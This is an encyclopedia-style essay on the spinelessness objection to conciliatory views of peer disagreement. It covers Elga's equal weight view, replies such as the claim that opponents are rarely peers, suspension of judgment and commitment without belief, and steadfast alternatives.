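# The spinelessness objection to conciliatory views of peer disagreement

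## The equal weight view and the charge that it leaves no convictions

The spinelessness objection is an argument against conciliatory views of disagreement in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and rational belief. On these views, learning that someone as reliable as you disagrees with you requires you to move towards that person's opinion. Steadfast views sometimes allow you to keep your opinion, or most of your confidence in it. Intelligent and well-informed people disagree about most contested questions in politics, ethics and philosophy, so if they all had to move towards one another, few of them could rationally hold a firm opinion on any such question. Adam Elga called this apparent result spinelessness in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), where he raised the problem in order to defend a conciliatory view against it.

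### Two diners and a bill

The standard example comes from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends finish dinner, agree on a 20% tip and decide to split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each share is $43, the other that it is $45. The two have divided many bills this way, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired tonight, has drunk more wine, or feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks the first diner should now treat the two answers as about equally likely.

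Philosophers describe such changes in terms of credence, a degree of confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the first diner begins with a credence of 0.9 in $43 and 0.05 in $45, and her friend's figures are the reverse. If they meet halfway, each ends with a credence of 0.475 in each answer and keeps 0.05 for the possibility that both answers are wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) points out, splitting their confidence in this way does not commit them to believing that the share is $44. In terms of belief rather than credence, the first diner used to believe that the share was $43 and now suspends judgment, neither believing nor disbelieving it.

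One argument for moving all the way to the midpoint uses Christensen's example of a doctor who puts 65% on one diagnosis and 35% on another, while a colleague with the same evidence has the figures reversed. Suppose the doctor knows from long experience that the colleague's reasoning is slightly more reliable. A patient would want the doctor to treat the illness the colleague favours, which makes sense only if the doctor should move more than halfway. If the doctor should move past the midpoint when the colleague is slightly more reliable, there is little reason to stop short of it when the two are equally reliable.

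The diners are epistemic peers, a term with two easily confused meanings. Earlier writers used it for people who match each other in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and familiarity with the evidence. For Elga, you count someone as a peer about a question if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken, supposing that you disagree about it. Someone can meet the first definition but not the second. You might consider a colleague your equal in training and care but have noticed that, when you disagree over long division, she is usually the one who is wrong. On Elga's definition, she is then not your peer about long division. An epistemic superior is someone you think is more likely than you to be right, supposing that you disagree. Both terms depend on your own estimate of the other person, which can be reasonable but wrong.

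### Elga's formulation

Elga's position is the equal weight view: a peer's assessment counts for as much as your own. His refined version also covers people who are not peers. Once you learn that an advisor has reached a different answer, your confidence in your own should match what Elga calls your "prior conditional probability" of being right in such a dispute. In symbols:

P_new(I am right) = P_prior(I am right | we disagree, and C)

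The vertical bar means "supposing that", and C stands for whatever you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. You should end up at the figure on the right, which is 50% if you and the advisor are peers. It can also be another figure, such as 80%, so the view does not always amount to averaging.

Elga uses "prior" to describe the opinion you hold once you set aside your own reasoning about the disputed issue and what you know of your friend's reasoning. It does not mean earlier in time, since you may have thought the issue through years before you met your friend, when you had no opinion of them at all. Elga compares setting aside this reasoning to saying what you think of Jennifer Lopez apart from what you read in the tabloids, when you have also met her.

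An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows why this step matters. You are very confident that global warming is happening, and you think your acquaintance Taylor is as likely as you are to judge the question correctly. If you suppose that Taylor denies it, you would still put the chance that you are right and she is wrong at over 95%. If you could use that figure to decide how much her dissent counts, hardly anyone's dissent could shake a belief you were already sure of. Christensen makes the same demand, now usually called independence, that you assess a dissenter's reliability without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question. For example, a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 55% may not argue that the data support 55%, that her equally good colleague arrived at 45%, and that the colleague must therefore have made a mistake.

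The other half of the formula, the circumstances, lets you stand firm in some disputes with people you normally trust. If you know that a friend thinks poorly in hot weather, you may discount her verdict on a hot day. Elga's main example is another restaurant bill. After a modest dinner you work out that each share is $28, and your friend announces $280. Before doing the sum, you would have said that you were equally likely to be right if you disagreed. You would probably also have said that if her answer ever struck you as insane, she would be the one who had made a mistake. Her answer now does strike you as insane, so under the formula you should favour $28. The circumstances can include how much coffee each of you drank, how sure each of you felt, and how absurd each finds the other's answer, but not the steps of your calculation, because weighing those would mean working through the disputed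 sum again.

Not everyone accepts this treatment. Suppose your friend finds $28 just as insane as you find $280, and each of you has been right in half of your past disputes of this kind. Elga accepts that you should be only 50% confident that you are right. Tomas Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, finds that deeply implausible, since you can simply see that $280 is wrong. In Christensen's version, the friend proposes a share larger than the entire bill. He appeals to a difference in method, since you have checked your answer against common sense and she evidently has not.

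Whoever is right about the absurd bill, the case offers little help with contested questions, where the error isn't obvious. Strong conviction doesn't help by itself either. In another of Christensen's cases, a friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and the ticket's number is the sum of three figures printed on it. You add them, see that the sum doesn't match the winning number, and are more than 99.9999% sure that she has lost. She adds them and says that she has won. If you can rule out a joke, your confidence should fall a long way, because one of you has added wrong and it could as easily be you.

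### The bootstrapping argument

In his main argument for the view, Elga considers what would follow over many disagreements if you could favor your own judgment over a peer's. Suppose you and a friend, whom you count as a peer, judge a series of horse races without learning the results. Suppose also that whenever you disagree, you may reasonably be 70% confident that you are the one who is right. A single disagreement would then give you some evidence that you are the better judge, since you would think it likely that you got the race right and she got it wrong. Over many disagreements, that evidence would accumulate. If the disputes are independent, for example, you would be about 85% sure after ten of them that you had been right in more than half, and over 99.99% sure after a hundred.

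But you have only compared two lists of verdicts. Elga calls it absurd that this comparison could show you are the better judge, so the 70% cannot have been reasonable. The same reasoning rules out any other figure above 50%, and a parallel argument rules out any figure below it, which leaves only 50%.

The name "bootstrapping" comes from an older puzzle about people who test their colour vision by looking at a red wall, noting that it is red, and counting this as evidence that their eyes work. Elga adds that it makes no difference who has really judged better. You may have judged the races far more accurately than your friend, but comparing verdicts gives you no evidence of that. He uses this point against two rival views. On the extra weight view, your own assessment counts for more because it is yours. On the right-reasons view, whoever has read the evidence correctly may keep their original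 opinion.

Bogardus, who accepts the equal weight view, thinks the argument would lose much or all of its force without our intuitions about cases like the restaurant bill. This matters because the spinelessness objection also rests on an intuition, though about a different kind of case.

### The objection

If you count many of your associates as peers on an issue that is at all difficult, Elga observes, they will hold a wide range of positions. The equal weight view requires you to give each of them the same weight as yourself. For example, if 100 equally trusted assessors, including you, divide evenly over five positions that exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, each position has twenty supporters and gets a credence of 20%. Even if you began 90% sure of your own answer, you should now think it 80% likely to be false and suspend judgment about which of the five is true.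 Most people seem to be in this situation on a great many issues, so the view seems to require them to give up nearly all their political, philosophical and scientific convictions. Elga finds it implausible that rationality could require people to "kiss them goodbye".

The head count is a simplification, as Elga notes, because it matters whether people reached their conclusions independently. Twenty philosophers who all took a position from the same teacher should count for less than twenty who each worked it out alone. But the same discount applies to your own side, so it gives you no general reason to expect the adjusted count to favor your position.

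Elga pairs spinelessness with a second worry, about self-trust, which arises even when your peers agree with you. Suppose you have 99 peers on some question and most of them share your opinion. You may keep your opinion, but your reason for keeping it has very little to do with your own study of the evidence, which gets only 1/100 of the total weight. You might as well have polled your peers, and you might even be tempted to skip studying the evidence. Elga connects this danger with *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?* (List and Pettit 2003), which is about Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, the majority verdict of independent judges, each more likely than not to be right, becomes more reliable as the group grows. But if everyone relied on the majority, there would be no independent verdicts to pool.

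### Van Inwagen and Pettit

Elga cites two forerunners for the spinelessness charge, and their arguments differ from his and from each other. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything* (1996), Peter van Inwagen asked how he could go on believing that free will is incompatible with determinism when David Lewis, a formidable philosopher, understood every argument he could offer and rejected the conclusion. He asked the same about politics, where learned and honest people disagree endlessly. His best guess was that he had some "incommunicable insight" that Lewis lacked, though he allowed that he might be wrong. He was sure only that the question had some good answer, because otherwise he would have to become what he called a philosophical sceptic, someone who has listened to many debates and never declared a winner. He was attacking a double standard rather than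 a theory of disagreement. Critics fault religious belief for lacking evidence that would convince everyone, but never apply that test to their own politics or philosophy.

Philip Pettit's *When to Defer to Majority Testimony* (2007, first published in 2006) is about deference, which means adjusting your opinion to someone else's because you trust their judgment, whether or not you find their reasons convincing. His opening case is a traffic accident. You think you saw a car go through a red light, but most of the equally well-placed bystanders report otherwise. Pettit objects that a general policy of siding with the majority can leave you with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose one witness says the driver was speeding and ran the light, a second says he only ran the light, and a third says he was only speeding. Different majorities then hold that he ran the light, that he was speeding, and that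 he did not do both, so anyone who defers on all three points contradicts herself. Pettit suggested deferring only to larger majorities, but a later paper by Christian List, *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, shows that this can produce inconsistency too.

So Pettit worries about coherence where van Inwagen worries about having no convictions left. Only van Inwagen's worry is spinelessness in Elga's sense.

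### Three premises

The objection is easiest to assess when set out as three claims:

1. The equal weight view is correct.
2. On most controversial questions, we count many of the people who disagree with us as peers.
3. Rationality cannot require us to suspend judgment on most controversial questions.

Opinions on such questions vary so widely that the first two claims together require us to suspend judgment. The third rules that out, so at least one of the three must be false.

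The third premise has the least argument behind it. Van Inwagen mostly reports that his beliefs seem to him undeniably true and that he does not want to end up a sceptic. J. Adam Carter, in *On Behalf of Controversial View Agnosticism*, explains part of the resistance to suspending judgment by noting how much of a person's social identity depends on taking sides in philosophy, religion, morality and politics. Suspending judgment would threaten that identity, but this is no evidence that the beliefs are rational. Some philosophers therefore reject the third premise and accept widespread suspension of judgment, and some of them add that a person can stay committed to a position without believing it. Defenders of steadfast views reject the first premise. Elga accepts the first and third but denies the second, because he thinks the people who oppose us on contested questions are rarely our peers.

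## Elga's reply: opponents on contested questions are rarely peers

If our opponents on contested questions are rarely our peers, the equal weight view rarely requires us to count their opinions as much as our own. Elga uses this to explain why you should lose confidence in your answer to a sum when a friend gets a different one, but seem free to keep your view on abortion when an equally clever friend disagrees.

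Fritz and McPherson point out in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics* that two simpler explanations fail. One is that people hold their moral beliefs more firmly. But being very confident in a sum doesn't justify staying that confident when a peer disagrees, as the lottery ticket example showed. The other is that moral questions matter more. But if you and your friends each work out in your heads the code for disarming a bomb that would otherwise kill thousands, and many of them get a different answer, you should still lose confidence in yours.

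### Ann and Beth

Elga says the difference is in how you judge the other person's reliability. Suppose you and a friend get different answers when you multiply 5243324 by 922. You can judge her reliability from her training and past results in mathematics, which don't depend on what the product is.

Contested questions are usually connected to other disputes. Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. The equal weight view requires Ann to set aside her reasoning about abortion, but she still has her opinions on the related questions, and they give her grounds to expect that Beth would be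 the one in error. So although Ann may think Beth is thoughtful, well informed and honest, she does not consider her a peer about abortion.

You can try the same test on an unfamiliar political question, before you have any idea what you will conclude, by imagining that you will end up disagreeing with an intelligent friend whose politics are opposed to yours. If you expect that you would be right, she is not your peer on that question. A friend who shares your political outlook may well be your peer, but she will usually agree with you. Elga concludes that on many controversial issues the people you count as peers mostly hold views like your own, so you can give their views equal weight and keep your convictions.

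A small calculation shows how much depends on Ann's rating of Beth. Suppose Ann's own reasoning leaves her 70% confident that abortion is permissible, and Beth, judging independently, says that it is not. Let r be the probability, in Ann's estimation, that Beth answers such a yes-or-no question correctly, whichever answer is true. Ann's new confidence should be:

0.7 × (1 − r) / [0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × r]

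The numerator is the chance that abortion is permissible and Beth wrongly denies it. The denominator adds the chance that it is impermissible and Beth is right. If Ann thinks Beth is 70% reliable, Ann's confidence falls to 50%. If she thinks Beth is 50% reliable, Beth's verdict is no more informative than a coin toss, and Ann's confidence stays at 70%. At 30%, Beth is wrong more often than right, so her disagreement raises Ann's confidence to about 84%. Elga accepts this last result, holding that if a friend has gone wrong often enough on related issues, her disagreement should make you more confident.

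Elga's reply has a gap, since Ann cannot ignore Beth merely because Beth is not her peer. If Ann thinks Beth is 60% reliable, she considers Beth her inferior, but by the same formula her confidence should still drop to about 61%. A second independent opponent of the same reliability would lower it to about 51%. To stay confident in the face of many opponents, Ann must either rate them little better than chance or have enough trusted allies to outweigh them.

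### Trusting the like-minded

Elga considers the objection that this amounts to an "ostrich-like policy" of listening only to people who already agree with you. He replies that Ann should still hear Beth's arguments with an open mind and change her view if one convinces her. The equal weight view concerns only the bare fact that Beth disagrees, when Ann doesn't know Beth's reasons or finds them unconvincing. He adds that few people agree with their political or philosophical allies about everything. A friend who differs from you a little on related matters may be almost as reliable as you are, and if she disagrees with you about a new question, you should move your view considerably towards hers. Elga thinks his view requires much more deference than most people show.

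Elga accepts that in practice you will defer most to people whose views on related questions resemble yours. This can make opponents disagree more strongly. If Ann and Beth start out 70% confident in opposite answers, and each thinks the other is only 30% reliable, each ends the conversation about 84% confident that the other is wrong. Both have followed Elga's rule, and at least one has become more confident in something false.

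Elga also uses the scarcity of peers to soften the self-trust problem, the worry that your own study of a question counts for only 1/100 when you have 99 peers. He accepts the figure. If 99 people whom you count as peers really have assessed a question independently, their verdicts should far outweigh yours, for the reason Condorcet gave. If each of 99 independent judges gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Hardly anyone would resist this in arithmetic, where you should be extremely confident in an answer that 99 equally good calculators all got, even if you got a different one. Elga admits that the result is a little odd for political questions, but he says you will have fewer peers on those than you first thought, and most of them will agree with you, so your own thinking can carry significant weight.

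### Treating the whole cluster as one dispute

Ann judges Beth less reliable because of Beth's views on souls, rights and the treatment of infants. Elga considers the objection that Ann isn't entitled to rely on her own views about those matters, since Beth disputes them too. According to the objection, Ann should treat the whole cluster of issues as one large question and set aside her reasoning about all of it before judging how reliable Beth is. She could then no longer count Beth's supposed mistakes against her and, the objection goes, would have to suspend judgment, as would the parties to most other serious disputes.

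Elga replies that once Ann has set so much aside, she no longer has any determinate opinion of Beth's reliability. He explains that you could set aside the tabloid stories about Jennifer Lopez because they had affected your beliefs in a fairly self-contained way. But if you had to set aside your beliefs that humans have bodies and that the Earth exists, there would be no answer to how confident you would then be that Lopez dated Ben Affleck, or that Hollywood exists, because too many of your other beliefs depend on the ones you have removed. Elga makes the same point in a note about a friend who denies that 1 + 1 = 2.

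Elga argues that the abortion cluster is a large and central part of Ann's moral and political outlook. To draw on what she knows of Beth's ability in mathematics, etiquette or film criticism, Ann would need an opinion on whether people who are good at those things also tend to judge moral questions well, and that opinion is bound up with the outlook she has set aside. She therefore has no prior probability for the equal weight view to work from, so the view does not require her to suspend judgment.

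Elga limits this answer to very deep disagreements. If Ann and Beth agreed on much of their politics and differed only about abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann might well count Beth as a peer or nearly one, and would then have to give Beth's view significant weight. He accepts that some disputes of this kind call for suspending judgment, but thinks they are only a small portion of disagreements about contested questions.

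### How much common ground is left?

Hilary Kornblith thinks opponents on abortion agree about much more than Elga allows. In *Belief in the Face of Controversy*, he pictures Ann as a typical American Democrat who supports abortion rights and Beth as a typical Republican who opposes them. He compares them with Zena, a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with both women about virtually every moral question. If Ann sets aside everything she and Zena dispute, she has almost nothing left by which to judge Zena's moral reliability. Elga's answer fits that case, but Ann and Beth see each other as decent, caring people whose judgment on many moral matters is trustworthy, which is why their disagreement troubles them. Kornblith argues that this gives them enough shared ground to count each other as peers.

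Kornblith says the same about his own field. Epistemologists disagree about whether facts outside a person's perspective, such as the reliability of their eyesight, can help justify their beliefs. Kornblith thinks they can, and he disagrees with his opponents about many related questions. Still, the two sides agree about which positions deserve serious consideration and what counts for or against them, so he regards his opponents as peers and concludes that he should suspend judgment.

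Some disputes don't come in clusters. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, gives the example of people who disagree about the moral status of animals but agree about nearly every other moral issue. Even when disputes come in clusters, the two sides often share many moral views. Cosker-Rowland cites surveys in which Americans split almost evenly on abortion, the death penalty and physician-assisted suicide. The two halves of the country very probably agree on more moral questions than Ann and Zena do.

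A defender of Elga could reply that agreement about easy questions is weak evidence of good judgment about hard ones. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to torture people for fun, just as almost everyone can add two and two, and the fact that two people can both add doesn't show that they are equally good at number theory. But Ann can't use this point to rank herself above Beth, because once she sets the disputed issues aside, her evidence about her own judgment is just as weak. Kornblith is right that Ann and Beth have some common ground, but he has not shown that they have enough to be exact peers.

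In *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness* (2016), James Fritz turns the problem into a dilemma about where one dispute ends and another begins. If the dispute is only about abortion, Ann may use her views about souls and rights as reasons to distrust Beth. Fritz objects that this threatens to permit dogmatism and makes the rational response depend on superficial questions about how to divide up a subject. If Ann instead treats the whole cluster of issues as the dispute, the moral beliefs she and Beth still share give her good reason to trust Beth's judgment. Either way, Fritz argues, conciliatory views would force people to revise some of their most secure moral beliefs.

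Elga defines the dispute narrowly when he explains why Ann rates Beth below herself, and broadly when he answers the cluster objection, so both halves of the dilemma apply to him. On the narrow definition, the charge of dogmatism is hard to avoid, because anyone with a systematic outlook could use one part of that outlook to dismiss people who reject another part. Treating the cluster as one dispute avoids that problem, but then Elga's reply depends entirely on his claim that little common ground remains.

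### Vavova on deep disagreement

In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014), Katia Vavova offers the best defence of Elga's general approach. She accepts that Ann and Beth have enough in common to be worried by each other's opinions, but argues that disagreements become less significant as they get deeper. The independence requirement stops you from dismissing people merely because they disagree with you, but it also excludes much of the evidence you could use to recognize them as peers.

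She imagines disagreeing with a stranger about whether an ice jam caused a leak in her office ceiling. She has lived in old Massachusetts houses and seen such leaks, but the stranger might be a Californian who has never seen snow, or someone from Wisconsin who knows more about such leaks than she does. She has no good reason to count the stranger as a peer or as an inferior. On this account, the moral disagreement that should trouble you most is with a friend who shares your politics but differs about abortion. Disagreement with an opponent from across the political spectrum should trouble you less, and disagreement with a homicidal sociopath hardly at all.

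The philosopher Nathan King doubts that missing evidence can protect a belief in this way. If you have no view about whether you are better placed than your opponent, he argues, your belief is at least partly undermined. Vavova replies by separating two rules:

- Revise your belief unless you have good independent reason to think that you are more likely to be right.
- Revise your belief if you have good independent reason to think that the other person is at least as likely to be right.

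Vavova rejects the first rule because of a character called Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything. Once you set aside all that you and Zelda dispute, you have no reasons left to show that you are more reliable than she is. The first rule would then make you give up nearly all your beliefs. Vavova regards this as the old problem of answering a total sceptic, which arises whether or not anyone disagrees with you. The second rule makes you revise your beliefs only when the disagreement gives you positive evidence that you have made a mistake.

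Kieran Setiya objects that Elga's answer brings back scepticism in another form. If your prior estimate of who would be right is indeterminate, your confidence after the disagreement should presumably be indeterminate too, which is no better than suspending judgment. Vavova answers that conciliatory views deal with only one kind of evidence. She compares them to David Lewis's Principal Principle, roughly the principle that your credence in an event should match its objective chance if you know that chance. When you don't know the chance, the principle gives no guidance, but other considerations can still settle what you should believe.

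This is a good answer to Setiya, but it makes the view more modest than Elga's original formula, which had no exception for cases with no prior estimate. Vavova also does not say that you may keep your belief in a very deep disagreement. She leaves that question to a general theory of rationality, which she does not supply. Sherman (2015), in *Unconfirmed Peers and Spinelessness*, discusses the related problem of opponents who might be peers but whose standing you cannot confirm.

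Vavova also accepts that conciliatory views require suspending judgment in some cases. Many apparent moral disputes are about facts, such as whether the death penalty deters crime, and others go too deep for the parties to count each other as peers. But friends who share a moral outlook may still disagree about euthanasia or capital punishment, and philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard and Peter Singer disagree about what makes actions right. Vavova thinks people in these cases should probably suspend judgment. She doesn't find this absurd, because the evidence on such questions is murky and people are easily biased about them, so a careful person would have had doubts before meeting any dissent. We can still be confident that pain is bad, for example, or that we should take care of our children, because almost nobody denies these things and we would have little reason to count anyone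 who did as a peer.

Cosker-Rowland replies that a disagreement can be fundamental without being broad. Two people might differ about animals because they start from different basic principles, yet agree about most other moral matters and respect each other's judgment. Each would then have good reason to count the other as roughly a peer, and the dispute would threaten a fundamental belief. This seems right by Vavova's own standard, which depends on how much common ground the two people have. Her defence is therefore strongest for beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, but the spinelessness objection concerns contested beliefs.

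Many of our moral beliefs might benefit from a conciliatory view. *Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism* (2023) argues that these beliefs need the support of other people's agreement, and that we can claim that support only if we also let disagreement count against us. This gives people a reason to accept a conciliatory view, but it doesn't restore their confidence on questions where opinion is divided.

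### When the experts disagree

Ann's own developed outlook lets her discount Beth, but many people have nothing comparable on specialized questions. Aidan McGlynn raised this problem in a blog post, *Elga on Disagreement* (2007), after hearing Elga present his argument. His example was the philosophy of vagueness, which studies words without sharp boundaries, such as "heap". Two leading authorities on vagueness, Crispin Wright and Timothy Williamson, disagree about it. Each might discount the other because they also disagree on related matters, such as whether to revise the rules of logic. McGlynn had thought hard about vagueness, but he regarded both men as his superiors and thought it would be presumptuous to dismiss either on such grounds. He concluded that he should suspend judgment, and that the same would hold on a wide range of issues.

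A commenter on the post replied that being more learned is different from being more likely to be right. His example was Dick Cheney, then the US vice president, who knew more about foreign policy than the commenter did but whose views the commenter trusted less than his own. On Elga's definition, someone who rejected enough of Williamson's other opinions might not count him as a superior. The commenter then partly withdrew the point, conceding that background disagreement might not give the same reason to discount Williamson's view. That concession seems right, since a newcomer to a technical subject has usually learned about the related issues from the experts too.

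McGlynn's conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose that two experts are each 80% reliable on a yes-or-no question, judge independently and give opposite answers. Their verdicts cancel out, so if you would be right 60% of the time on your own, you may remain 60% confident in your answer, provided you reached it independently. If you took it from one expert's book, it adds no evidence, and you should be 50% confident. So on technical questions that divide the experts, most outsiders can have at best a weak opinion, and Elga's reply does not change that. McGlynn reports that Christensen, responding to Elga's talk, suggested replacing "spinelessness" with "open-mindedness". The new name fits these questions better, since hardly anyone would call it spineless to have no firm view on a technical topic such as vagueness.

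## Other answers: suspend judgment, commit without belief, or give up equal weight

### Suspending judgment

Kornblith thinks we should suspend judgment about technical topics like vagueness, and also about most of philosophy and many moral and political questions. He comes to this conclusion reluctantly, since he has strong opinions on these questions himself.

He starts with fields whose experts usually come to agree. When Kurt Gödel published his proof that arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every arithmetical question), mathematicians came to accept it. Only a much less able community could have studied the same proof and agreed that it was mistaken. Fashion experts also agree about the proper width of lapels, but they could easily have settled on a different width and will do so within a few years, so their agreement is no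 evidence that this year's width is right. Mathematicians have a long record of results that last, so if nearly all of a mathematician's colleagues disagree with her, she should conclude that she has probably made a mistake. If they are evenly divided, she should suspend judgment.

Philosophers have no such record, but Kornblith argues that this doesn't entitle each of them to trust their own judgment. He thinks they should suspend judgment whether or not philosophers are generally reliable. If they are, their division over a question is a reason to have no opinion on it, as in mathematics, and if they aren't, nobody has a good basis for an opinion. Experts will also disagree about whether any small area of philosophy is finally making progress, so appealing to such progress doesn't avoid the problem.

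A field can fail to reach agreement even when some of its members judge well, because the others may not recognise them as good judges. But to rely on this, you would need a reason to count yourself among the good judges, and Kornblith insists that the reason be independent of the dispute. His example is evidence that kidnappers had forced your opponents to state their views at gunpoint. In politics, you may sometimes have independent evidence that an opponent is biased, but you can't infer bias from your belief that she is wrong.

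Philosophers disagree about whether this much suspension of judgment is a problem. Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), rejects the equal weight view for other reasons but doesn't think this result counts much against it, because he finds it plausible that most of us are too confident about controversial matters. Elizabeth Jackson, in *How Low Can You Go?*, thinks it "implausibly strong" to call philosophers irrational for believing a view they have developed for years and defended against every major objection. Both could be right, since people who are too confident may only need to lower their confidence, without giving up their beliefs.

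By his own standard, Kornblith should also suspend judgment about how to respond to disagreement, because philosophers disagree about that too. This doesn't show that he is wrong, but it makes his position hard to hold firmly.

Kornblith wants philosophers to keep thinking about these questions. He expects them to form views as they work through the arguments, and he hopes their work will eventually lead to the kind of progress that mathematics has made. In the meantime, he thinks they should admit, in quieter moments, that their views are unjustified. It would be strange to spend a career defending a position while admitting that belief in it is unjustified, and some philosophers have looked for an attitude that would make better sense of such a career.

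### Commitment without belief

In *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019), Zach Barnett assumes that philosophers cannot rationally believe most of their controversial views. They could still defend these views, as competitive debaters defend whichever side they are given. But Barnett thinks something would be missing, because many philosophers argue for views that seem right to them and that they reached through their own thinking. They may also do better work when they argue for such views.

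He proposes that your philosophical view should be your "disagreement-insulated inclination", the position the evidence seems to you to support when you set aside what other philosophers think. A juror does something similar when a judge tells her to disregard a video the police obtained without a warrant. She knows what the video showed, but she can still ask what the rest of the evidence supports.

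Barnett's example is Pat, who accepts physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. At first most specialists agree with her. Later most of them become dualists, who think the mind is something beyond the physical. Pat studies the new arguments and finds them weak. Since she respects these specialists, her credence in physicalism may fall below 50%, and if she had to bet, she should bet on dualism. Barnett thinks she is still a sincere physicalist, and that she can be rational too, provided that the evidence she is considering supports physicalism.

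A group can benefit when its members hold views in this way. Barnett imagines a team of five who work separately on a logic problem whose answer is either p or not-p, and then vote one after another. Vi gets 90% of such problems right, and the others get 75%. Your answer is p, but Vi votes first and chooses not-p. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, you should now be only 25% confident in p. But if everyone copies Vi, the team is right 90% of the time, and if everyone votes for their own answer, it is right about 93% of the time. So you should vote for p even though you think it is probably wrong.

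This gives people a good reason to keep arguing for minority views, but it doesn't let them act on those views. In another of Barnett's cases, 45 of 50 doctors think drug X works better than drug Y, and in past disputes of this kind the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly, one of the five who favour Y, may do her research on Y but should give her patients X. Similarly, an expert who disagrees with most of his colleagues about a policy should make his case to them in committee, but if he is the governor and can decide alone, he should follow the majority. Barnett leaves open how such a person should vote as an ordinary citizen, and he says that an insulated inclination is no general substitute for belief. So the proposal only partly answers the objection for someone whose convictions guide what she eats, whom she votes for or which causes she supports.

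Will Fleisher proposed a related attitude, endorsement, in 2018. As Jackson explains it, someone who endorses a theory is disposed to assert and defend it, reasons from it, and lets it shape her research, without having to believe it. A research community is more likely to find the truth in the long run if its members endorse a wide range of theories, which gives each member a reason to endorse one. Endorsement is tied to a particular field of inquiry, so the same person may drop the theory outside her research or endorse a rival theory in another field.

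Jackson objects that this answer is still spineless. If you are convinced that factory farming is wrong, being allowed to act as though it were wrong will hardly satisfy you if you may not believe it. A commitment that you can drop when you leave the seminar room seems even weaker. Her objection is strongest for moral convictions, which people expect to keep outside the seminar room. A physicist exploring an unlikely theory may only need to endorse it.

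Jackson herself answers that you should lower your credence when peers disagree but may keep your belief. She compares this to a three-horse race in which the favourite has a 48% chance of winning. You can reasonably believe that the favourite will win, even though it will probably lose, because it has a better chance than either rival. Similarly, you might believe one of three theories of free will with a credence of 48%. The comparison doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, such as whether abortion is permissible, because if your answer is less than 50% likely, the only other answer is more likely.

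She has another example that doesn't need several rivals. A witness who is 85% reliable says that a Blue Bus Company bus hit a pedestrian, and you then learn that the company ran only 5% of the buses in that part of town. The probability that it was a Blue bus is now about 23%, but Jackson, following Martin Smith, thinks you may go on believing the witness. Many people would stop believing that it was a Blue bus. Jackson also accepts that belief may not be enough to act on when a mistake would be morally serious. You might believe that eating factory-farmed meat is permissible, for example, but still avoid it because you could easily be wrong. Her view lets you keep more conviction than Barnett's does, but leaves a similar gap between conviction and action.

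### Opponents you cannot assess

Sherman's Earn-a-Spine View concerns opponents whom you can neither confirm nor rule out as peers. You may stay confident against them if you can name an advantage you think you have over them and are justified in claiming it. For example, when Vavova disagreed with the stranger about her leaking ceiling, she could have pointed to her years in old Massachusetts houses, since most people have never lived in one.

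The requirement of justification makes this harder than it may look. Almost anyone can think of some advantage, but many such claims are unjustified. Someone who has read the main studies on a minimum wage may reasonably think she knows more about it than a randomly chosen opponent, but she can't claim to be more honest or more intelligent without evidence. If she then learns that the opponent is a labour economist, she has to find another advantage or give up her confidence. The view therefore helps most against the many anonymous people who disagree with you, and least against the well-informed opponents who made van Inwagen uneasy.

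### Giving up equal weight

The simplest steadfast view is the extra weight view, which lets you favour your own assessment even over that of a known peer. Ruth Weintraub (2023) notes in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?* that Ralph Wedgwood permits a modest bias of this kind.

A case from Kelly gives some support to the idea that both sides of a disagreement can reasonably stand firm. Suppose your credence in a hypothesis is 0.7, a peer's is slightly lower, and each of you has always thought the other's credence reasonable too. Neither of you seems to have a reason to move. A defender of equal weight can reply that a body of evidence makes only one credence rational, so at least one of you has made a mistake. Kelly finds this extreme, since even a tiny departure from that credence would be irrational. But Kelly's case concerns a small difference. To protect your convictions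 about abortion in the same way, you would have to say that the same evidence makes it reasonable for one person to be sure that abortion is permissible and for another to be sure that it is not.

Kelly agrees with Elga that the bootstrapping argument defeats the extra weight view. You and your friend could each treat the same series of disagreements as evidence of being the better judge, even if one of you had judged badly throughout.

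The right-reasons view favours only the person who has read the evidence correctly, and Kelly came close to it in a 2005 paper. Kornblith recounts that Kelly imagined a student learning about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory that divided the experts. Kelly also imagined a possible world with exactly the same arguments, where everyone she meets favours the same solution. He doubted that she should believe something different in that world, and concluded that she should look only at the arguments. Kornblith replies that agreement among decision theorists is good evidence, because decision theory is a formal field with a record of progress much like that of mathematics.

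By 2010 Kelly had changed his mind. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each independently judges it unsound. They are all wrong, but it would be unreasonable for her to remain almost certain. If she should be less confident after hearing from all of them, she should have become slightly less confident after hearing from the first.

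Kelly's new position, the total evidence view, is that you should consider both the original evidence and what your peers make of it. Suppose you and a peer study the same evidence, which makes a hypothesis 20% likely. You correctly give it a credence of 0.2, but your peer misreads the evidence and gives it 0.8. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5. He thinks you should both end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, since the evidence still counts against the hypothesis after you have compared opinions.

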